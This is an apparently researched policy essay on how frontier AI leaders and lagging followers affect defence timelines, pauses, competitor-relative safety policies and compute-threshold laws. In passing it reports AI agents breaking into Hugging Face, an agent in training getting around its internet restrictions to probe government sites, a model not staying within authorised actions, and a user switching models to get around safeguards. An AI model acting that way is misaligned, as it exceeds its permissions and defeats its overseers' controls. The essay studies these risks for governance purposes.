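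Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. When he gave the advice, British organisations were already about three months into the time they had to prepare, and they were still responding to Mythos Preview, which came out five months before Astra. Anthropic's ledger shows almost no progress on open-source fixes between September and November. If leaders make a jump every five months and defenders need longer than that to respond, unfinished work from one jump carries over into the next.

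### If the leader says nothing

Glasswing worked as a warning because Anthropic published what the model could do without releasing it to the public. Some partners had already been using it for weeks. A leader could instead keep a new capability to itself, perhaps to protect a commercial advantage or because its government wanted to use it for espionage.

Suppose the leader waits *w* months before telling defenders. Their buffer shrinks by the same amount:

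exposure = *D* + *w* − *L*

With a defence time of six months and a lag of four months, a one-month delay raises the exposure from two months to three. If the leader never discloses the capability, defenders learn of it only when a follower reaches it, so *w* equals *L* and the exposure is the full six months.

Secrecy might also lengthen the lag by preventing distillation. But defenders can't use the extra months if they don't know they have them. Government testing offers some protection, because an institute such as CAISI or AISI may see a model before the public does and can warn operators of critical systems. OpenAI worked with CAISI on testing GPT-5.5 and its cyber version before release.

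### Open models in defenders' hands

Open-weight models can help organisations outside the leaders' programmes defend themselves faster. Hugging Face, for example, relied on GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 break-in, when the leaders' models refused to help. Investigators have to give a model the attackers' code and commands, which safeguards can misclassify as a request for help with an attack.

Defenders have other reasons to prefer an open model. As AISI notes, an organisation can run one on its own computers without sending data to the developer, which matters when the data include passwords or customers' records. The developer also can't withdraw it. Access to closed models is less certain. In 2026, for example, the American government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

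However, attackers get an open model on the same day as defenders. A small company that had no access to Mythos Preview and started looking for flaws only when GLM-5.3 came out got no benefit from the lag. It was exposed for the whole time it took to find and fix those flaws. It could have started earlier with a weaker public model, which Anthropic says can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The open release is better for that company than having no tool, but the company would have been safer if it had received the tool before attackers did.

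### Vaccines and DNA orders

Covid-19 vaccines are the best guide to how fast a vaccine can arrive. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received a dose in March. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December, about 11 months after the sequence was published. Half of the world's population had received at least one dose by about November 2021, 22 months after publication. Years of earlier research on related viruses helped, so a vaccine for a less familiar pathogen could take longer.

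This makes the stronger claim about leaders' models hard to defend for vaccines. Design was already quick, and trials and manufacturing took up most of the 11 months. If AI had removed all the work before the first human trial, the process would still have taken about nine months. AI might speed up trials and manufacturing too, but people's immune systems would still take weeks to respond, and trials would still have to wait for results.

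The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants vaccines to be ready for authorisation within 100 days of recognising a new threat. That would fit within a four-month lag, although vaccinating billions of people would take much longer.

The lag helps vaccine work only if people know which pathogen to prepare for. If a leader's model shows that novices could make a known virus, researchers can start on that virus at once. If the danger is a novel agent, nobody knows what to vaccinate against until patients fall ill, so the 11 months begin only then. Preparations that work against many pathogens avoid this problem. Toner, who says she is not a biosecurity expert, suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing antiviral drugs that work on many viruses.

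Screening DNA orders also works before anyone falls ill. A company that makes DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The check is quick, but getting suppliers to adopt it is slow. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for screening rules, and the resulting requirement for federally funded buyers took effect 18 months later, in April 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

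Defenders had more warning about novices using known pathogens than the cyber lag would suggest. Toner noted in 2025 that OpenAI had already described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. OpenAI first rated a model High in biology that July, 11 months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Nobody has established that GLM-5.2 was the first follower to reach that level, but if it was, there was time to put screening rules into effect.

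### Exposure by domain

The table applies the formula to lags of four and eight months. The first defence time combines Anthropic's average of two weeks for a patch with the roughly 45 days the software industry usually allows for installing it. The times for volunteer projects and old equipment are assumptions. The biological rows assume defensive work starts when the leader demonstrates the capability, and that the cyber lags also apply to biology.

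| Defence | Months needed (*D*) | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a reported flaw and install the update | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear a volunteer project's backlog (assumed) | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Replace old industrial equipment (assumed) | 60 | 56 | 52 |
| Bring in DNA screening rules at the American pace | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Develop and authorise a vaccine at Covid-19 speed | 11 | 7 | 3 |
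| Give half the world a first dose at Covid-19 speed | 22 | 18 | 14 |

Doubling the lag halves the volunteer project's exposure but reduces the old equipment's by only 7%. Delaying followers therefore helps most where defenders are already close to finishing. Where the work takes years, defenders would gain more by starting before a leader demonstrates the danger.

### Late defences

The same amount of exposure is more dangerous in some cases than in others. When an attacker exploits a software flaw, the first victims suffer, but other organisations learn what happened, and a patch then prevents even the most capable models from exploiting that flaw. A company with tested backups can restore most of what it lost. If defenders are a few months late, more break-ins usually happen during those months, but defenders can recover from many of them.

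If a pathogen spreads between people, the first successful attack could cause a catastrophe. The outbreak would continue after the initial exposure ended, and a late vaccine would help only people who had not yet died or fallen ill. Remedy, one of the measures that Bernardi and colleagues describe, can therefore do much less in this case, so defenders have to rely more on avoidance and defence and prepare both in advance.

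If there were a 1% chance each month that someone released such a pathogen while society was exposed, the chance of at least one release would be about 3% over 3 months and about 17% over 18 months. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why the length of exposure matters when a single release is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Cyberattacks can cause permanent harm as well. Restoring a system from backup does not undo the theft of personal data or the death of a patient caused by a hospital outage. Delay is therefore more dangerous for the operators of hospitals, power grids and water systems than for most companies, and they often run the old equipment that takes longest to fix.

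## Do followers change how the leading companies behave?

Followers can influence leaders without overtaking them. A leader that wants more time for safety work has to consider how soon a follower would catch up. Several large developers also reserve the right to relax their safeguards when a rival's are weaker. Leaders still paused some of their work in 2026, but only for weeks, while some people think safety requires a pause of a year or more.

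Followers could raise catastrophic risk even if their own models never harmed anyone, because a leader might skip safety work that it would have done without a close competitor.

### How long can a leader pause?

Suppose a developer leads by *L* months and stops improving its models for *m* months. If the follower keeps its usual pace, the leader resumes with a smaller lead:

remaining lead = *L* − *m*

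| Length of pause | Remaining lead, starting from 4 months | Remaining lead, starting from 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 3.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Three months | 1 month | 5 months |
| Six months | −2 months | 2 months |
| One year | −8 months | −4 months |
| Two years | −20 months | −16 months |

A negative number means that the follower has overtaken the leader. A leader that feared this would end its pause earlier, so a follower can shorten a pause without ever taking the lead.

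Slowing down uses up the lead in the same way. A leader that works at half speed for 12 months loses six months of its lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the best-known case for slowing down. He had concluded that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

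He distinguishes pacing from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would check. He argues that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

A one-year delay is longer than any lag that evaluators measured in 2026. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites Amodei's acknowledgment that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than that lead. His limit depends on who the follower is, and Mistral could be just as close behind without worrying him in the same way.

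Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei thinks such agreements would need strong verification, or would have to be so limited that a country could not gain a decisive military advantage by breaking one.

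He would also try to make *L* larger. He wants the United States and its allies to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and remote use of data centres, and prevent theft of model weights. Kumari reports that he thinks this could widen the American lead over three to five years. But the danger he describes could arrive in 6 to 12 months, so most of the extra lead might come too late for the slowdown he wants.

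NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China could retaliate against the restrictions by limiting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead. He therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. Amodei (2026) had rejected a pause the day before in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

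### If followers depend on the leader

The formula assumes that a follower keeps its pace when the leader slows, but a follower that learns from the leader's models may slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) compares Chinese developers to cyclists who draft behind a leader to face less wind. A follower can benefit from a leader's work by distilling its models, adopting methods that leaders have already proven, or buying the same specialised training data months later at a much lower price.

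ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about half. There is little evidence for the distillation estimate.

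These numbers suggest a range for how long the leading American companies could pause together. Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months if they kept all the benefit of drafting, and in 13 or 14 months if they lost all of it. The actual time is probably in between, because they could keep learning from existing models for a while. A one-year pause might then just fit within the lead, but a two-year pause would not.

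ChinaTalk also considers a policy that gives up less of the lead, in which companies continue their research but wait longer to release each model. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the true gap might not shrink at all. The delay would give evaluators more time to test for misuse, but it would do much less to prevent loss of control, since the new models would already be running inside the company.

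Leading companies can also make it harder for followers to distill their models, which means training on the models' outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic claims that early evidence shows a 90% to 99% drop in the data that distillers collect. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around this. Programming is especially hard to protect, because a customer can see which files the model edits and which tests it runs.

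A leader that slows down alone can also shorten the adaptation buffer. Suppose a leader would cross a dangerous threshold in January 2027 and a follower in August. If the leader delays until July, a follower that advances independently still crosses in August, and defenders get one month of warning instead of seven. If the follower depends completely on the leader, it crosses in February 2028, so the delay postpones the danger from both models by six months. The value of slowing down alone therefore depends heavily on how much followers rely on the leader's progress.

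### The case for judging risk at the margin

Followers also affect how carefully leaders guard their models. When deciding how strict to be, a company can consider its model's marginal risk, meaning how much danger the model would add. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several baselines for measuring this: what people can do unaided, the tools of an earlier year, the company's previous model, or a competitor's current one. A rival's carelessness can loosen the company's standard only if the company uses the competitor baseline.

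The argument for using a competitor as the baseline is that strict filters on a leader's model would barely reduce the number of attacks if an equally capable open-weight model already helps anyone who asks. Attackers would use the open-weight model instead, while the leader's legitimate customers would face more refusals.

For misuse, that reasoning holds only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three:

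- Attackers know that the unguarded model exists and can do what they need.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using two unguarded models together.

The evidence is mixed on whether safeguards push people who might misuse AI to other models. The ARTEX operator easily switched to Chinese models after running into Opus 5.5's safeguards. But the people whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons work chose a leading company's model with safeguards, even though open-weight models were available. If Anthropic had relaxed its safeguards on the grounds that those people could switch, it might have helped people who had not switched.

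For accidents and loss of control the reasoning is much weaker, because each badly controlled system is a separate chance of disaster. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Developers | Total risk if *p* is 1% | Risk added by the last developer | Total risk if *p* is 50% | Risk added by the last developer |
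|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 point | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 2% | 1 point | 75% | 25 points |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1 point | 96.9% | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.9 points | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

If each developer has a low probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, total risk rises almost in proportion to the number of developers. When *p* is high, the tenth developer adds almost nothing because catastrophe is already nearly certain. A company that considered only the risk it added would therefore find a high *p* more reassuring than a low one.

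Real developers are not independent. They use similar methods and so may share the same faults, in which case the total rises more slowly than the table suggests. Williams and colleagues also say it could rise faster if several escaped systems exchanged code or made each other's behaviour worse.

### Who sets the standard?

Once every company compares itself with the others, each can use the others as an excuse. Suppose two careful companies relax their safeguards because a third has weak ones. The least responsible company has then set the standard for all three, and it can point out that its safeguards are no worse than anyone else's. This can happen suddenly or through gradual increases, as in the earlier example of five successive open-weight releases.

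Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also imagine a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each owner could truthfully say the worker would have become ill anyway, but if that excuse worked, nobody would be responsible for the death.

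Companies may also misjudge their rivals. To honestly justify lowering its protections because of a rival's model, a company has to establish that the model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that lowering its own would not raise the total risk. In May 2025 Anthropic was not certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold, and it would know even less about a competitor's closed model. A company under commercial pressure also has an interest in deciding that its rivals are careless.

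Williams and colleagues still consider marginal risk a sensible approach in general. Most of these problems come from using competitors as the baseline.

### What company policies allow

By October 2025, at least six companies referred to competitors' models in their safety policies, explicitly or by implication. The wording below comes from the excerpts that Williams and colleagues collected, and companies may have revised it since.

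| Company and date of policy | What the policy allows or takes into account |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical system without comparable ones, but only if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" |
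| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google might adjust the security around a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft counts the help a model gives beyond existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models" |

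Amazon's threshold, which measures help beyond publicly available tools, is the sixth. Taken literally, Meta's wording would mean that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because the catastrophe could occur with the other.

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It has to confirm rigorously that the rival has released such a system and admit publicly that it is changing its own safeguards. It also promised to keep them "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information to support this claim. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom but not stop it, because each company could loosen its safeguards while staying slightly stricter than the last one that did.

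Anthropic has widened its exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have consulted governments first. From October 2024 it covered any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

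Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, went further. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause when it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The policy's appendix on commitments related to competitors was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

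Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in a post on the new policy that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone.

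This is the clearest case of competition changing a leader's commitments, but followers were only part of that competition. If Anthropic stopped alone, its nearest rivals, OpenAI and Google, would overtake it long before Moonshot or Z.ai could, so the followers' lag would hardly matter. The lag would limit how long a slowdown could last only if the leaders slowed down together, as in Amodei's second step.

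No company is publicly known to have lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't made one. The other companies' silence is weaker evidence. A company can also get a similar result without using a clause. Anthropic did so by rewriting its policy, and OpenAI did so by comparing gpt-oss with existing models when deciding whether to release it.

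### The pauses of 2026

Pressure from followers was not strong enough to keep leaders from pausing some work in the summer and autumn of 2026, when GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were a few months behind them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

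OpenAI went further in September, pausing training of its latest models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

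These decisions show that a leader will accept some delay when its own systems alarm it, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept a long one. The two-week pause didn't stop all progress, and even if it had, it would have used up about an eighth of a four-month lead. By December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's work on new models cannot have stopped for long.

The measures that leaders have proposed are also short. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland modelled how far such measures would push back two milestones, the full automation of AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work:

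| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He also estimated that delaying one pretraining run (the first large stage of training) by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. All of these estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

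Nearly all of these delays would fit within the measured lags. Followers may have limited the delays that leaders were willing to consider, but commercial rivalry between the leaders would produce the same pattern. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also thinks that careful companies can lead others to be more careful, because recruits and customers reward good practice. Z.ai's two-week hold on the weights of GLM-5.3 might be an example of a follower copying a leader's caution.

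### Is the follower threat exaggerated?

President Trump has rejected calls to slow down because he fears losing the American lead over China, and Kumari quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), his former AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, thinks this worry has more to do with psychology than with capability. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit one seemed to be that larger was always better. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit on speed. Some people want to widen the lead by using AI that improves itself, which is one of the main dangers that a slowdown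 is meant to reduce.

She also examines China's supposed advantages and finds that most would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

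*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reached a similar view. It estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power was worth a lead of one to two years, and argued that safety rules would shorten that lead too little to matter. The argument works for rules that delay a leader by a few weeks, but not for a pause of a year or two, which would use up the whole lead.

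Leading companies have a commercial interest in how people see this threat. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Restrictions on chips and distillation would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. The argument may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to rely on independent measurements of the lag.

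Those measurements could miss unreleased models, and Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026) that Chinese developers might have very good ones. ChinaTalk thinks the measurements are more likely to understate the American lead, because Chinese companies tend to release models quickly while American companies hold their best models back for months. It estimates that this adds about two months to the lead.

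If the lead is seven months, a three-month joint pause by the American companies would leave them four months ahead even if Chinese developers didn't slow down. Someone who opposes that pause needs a reason other than the lag, such as doubt that the companies would use the time well or all keep to the agreement.

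## Do laws and policies cover followers?

Laws cover some followers, mainly those that use a lot of computation for training. The European Union's AI Act and three American state laws on frontier AI all use thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model. A follower that reaches a dangerous capability with less computation can stay below the threshold, and the laws may be hard to enforce against a foreign follower above it.

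### Choosing a trigger

To choose a trigger, the condition that brings a model under a law, lawmakers have to take a position on followers. If only leaders matter, the trigger should cover only the most advanced models of the day. If a fixed level of capability is dangerous whoever reaches it, the trigger should cover every model above that level, including those that reach it later.

California's legislators sided, at least for now, with the view that laws should cover only the leaders. Their law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislators also acknowledged that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need another law.

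An earlier version of the bill covered more developers. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators responded to opponents by excluding models below the computing threshold. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers.

New York's legislators at first covered some followers in the RAISE Act. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the 2025 version, which included models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. But the duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small company that distilled one cheap model would have been exempt.

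Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment dropped the distillation clause, yearly independent audits, and a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model only by the number of operations used to train it.

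Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier models.

| Law | Trigger | Absolute or relative? | Does it cover a cheap or distilled follower? | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption of "systemic risk" above 10^25 training operations | Fixed line standing in for a relative test | Below the line, only if the European Commission designates the model | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control |
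| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with the strictest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Fixed line, with a yearly review to keep it at the frontier | Not below the line | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Fixed line | Not below the line, since the amendment | Similar to California, but with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement |
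| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same as California | Fixed line | Not below the line | Similar to New York, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

None of these lines is a fully absolute threshold, because each measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. The EU's line is a proxy for how a model compares with the leaders. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains that the Act targets capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition so that it applies to models at the frontier. If legislators raise the line as leaders spend more, the law will stop covering followers even as their models become more dangerous.

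The state laws' definitions of harm are closer to the absolute view. They cover a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer can disregard information that is already public, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't dismiss dangerous advice because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice, although several company policies allow that kind of comparison.

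State laws require the followers they cover to write and follow their own frameworks, so even these followers could set lenient thresholds and comply without matching the leaders' safeguards.

### How a cheap follower stays below the line

Suppose a leader uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that crosses a biology threshold. Five months later, a follower matches it with one-eleventh as many operations, the ratio Epoch AI estimated for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. That is about 1.8 × 10^25, above the European compute threshold but far below the state one. A follower that needed only one-thirtieth of the leader's operations, about 7 × 10^24, would be below both. All three models could give the same help to someone making a weapon.

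Distillation makes this easier. The state laws count the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. On that wording, a follower that trains on a leader's answers does not have to count the operations used to train the leader's model.

Time has a similar effect. If the training operations needed for a given capability halve every nine months, as they did for ImageNet, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in January 2027 could be matched with 10^26 by October 2027 and 10^25 by spring 2030. A threshold meant to track a fixed capability would have to fall by about 60% a year. California's review is more likely to raise its threshold than lower it.

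The revenue threshold leaves a second gap. A developer above 10^26 operations but below $500 million in revenue must report serious incidents and publish basic facts such as a model's release date and intended uses. It does not have to publish a safety framework or an assessment of catastrophic risk, and New York's fines apply only to large developers. These lighter rules could apply to a young company that releases a highly capable model, but not to a subsidiary of a large company, because the laws count affiliates' revenue.

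European regulators have more ways to reach a cheap follower. The European Commission treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations, and such models carry lighter duties, such as complying with copyright law. The Commission can also subject a model to stricter duties by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

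But the Commission has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A follower that reached a dangerous level a year late might not qualify, because the leaders would be more capable by then. A follower above 10^25 could make a similar argument to escape the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that companies can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk.

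The Commission also depends on developers to count their own operations. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or expecting to reach that number.

People who modify somebody else's model are mostly outside these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training operations. Removing refusals from an open-weight model takes far less than that.

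### How many models would a regulator have to watch?

A lower threshold would cover more followers but also give regulators more work. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would be covered. They projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and ran the forecast 1,000 times. The table gives their median results.

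| Year | Models ever released above 10^25 operations | Models ever released above 10^26 operations | New models that year within a factor of 10 of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

These numbers are uncertain, with 90% ranges for 2028 of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. When Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, the actual counts all fell within its ranges. Their database leaves out less prominent models, which makes the forecast too low. It also counts models that companies offer only in China, where European and American rules would not apply.

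The medians imply about 22 new models above the European threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028. If each model took the same amount of work, a regulator would need more than twice as many staff within three years. A regulator that monitored only models close in size to the largest one would have about 15 new models a year throughout.

Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models altogether. Excluding models that used much less computing than the leaders would remove followers first. For example, a rule covering only models within a factor of ten of GPT-5's computing would narrowly exclude Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

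### Rules and borders

A closed follower needs customers, which gives regulators some leverage. If Mistral or Amazon broke European rules, officials could threaten its sales in Europe. An open-weight developer can publish a model once and never deal with the people who download it.

New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the law defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. A Chinese developer above the law's threshold might therefore owe New York a transparency report once people there could download its model. Collecting a fine from a company with no US office or assets would be much harder. California's law has no express territorial limit, but Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside California.

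New York's law does not let regulators use its frontier developer rules against American companies that only run foreign models for customers. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is stricter with hosts than New York's law, since it provides for security reviews of some of them.

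National measures in 2026 also focused on American companies. In September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). No Chinese or European developer signed, and neither did Amazon. When American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation that month, they advised American developers to detect distillation, change how their models respond to it and share intelligence with one another, according to Defense One.

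The state laws may not last, either. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override them.

### Regulating only leaders, or every dangerous model

The case for regulating only leaders is mostly practical. There are few of them, they can afford lawyers and evaluators, and they usually reach new capabilities first. The state laws require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous capability before the public does and warn defenders while followers are still catching up. The main objection is that the rules don't cover a follower that releases a model with the same capability and weaker safeguards.

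Rules based on capability would treat equally dangerous models alike, no matter how late they came out or how little they cost. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example of what happens without such rules. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic applied precautionary protections to Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek published an updated open-weight R1 that outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how much a model can help someone build weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no law required DeepSeek to test whether it was.

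The main objection to capability rules is that somebody has to test a model to learn whether the rules apply to it. Under California's law, reviewers should favour definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Developers can estimate the number of training operations fairly well beforehand, but they may not know what a model can do until they have finished training it. Testing is also expensive for small companies.

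A regulator could combine the two approaches by using a computing threshold to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which duties apply. Suppose that in 2028 it gave each of the 48 new models above 10^25 operations a two-week screening, and gave the most capable quarter a six-month evaluation. If one person did each test, the work would take 408 weeks of staff time, compared with 1,248 if every model had the full evaluation. This would still miss followers below the threshold, so the regulator would also need the power to test any that did unexpectedly well on public benchmarks.

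*Beyond the Binary* proposes a stricter rule for open weights: developers would publish them only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. It recommends that government institutes such as AISI develop the thresholds and testing methods now, because formal international standards take too long. It also warns European officials against examining closed models rigorously while paying little attention to similar open ones. The proposal depends on several countries, including China, adopting similar standards, because if developers in one country hold back a model, developers in another can release a similar one.

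Since nobody can recall published weights, officials would have to act before an open release. The state laws require a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" a release, so a developer could publish its risk assessment and its weights on the same day.
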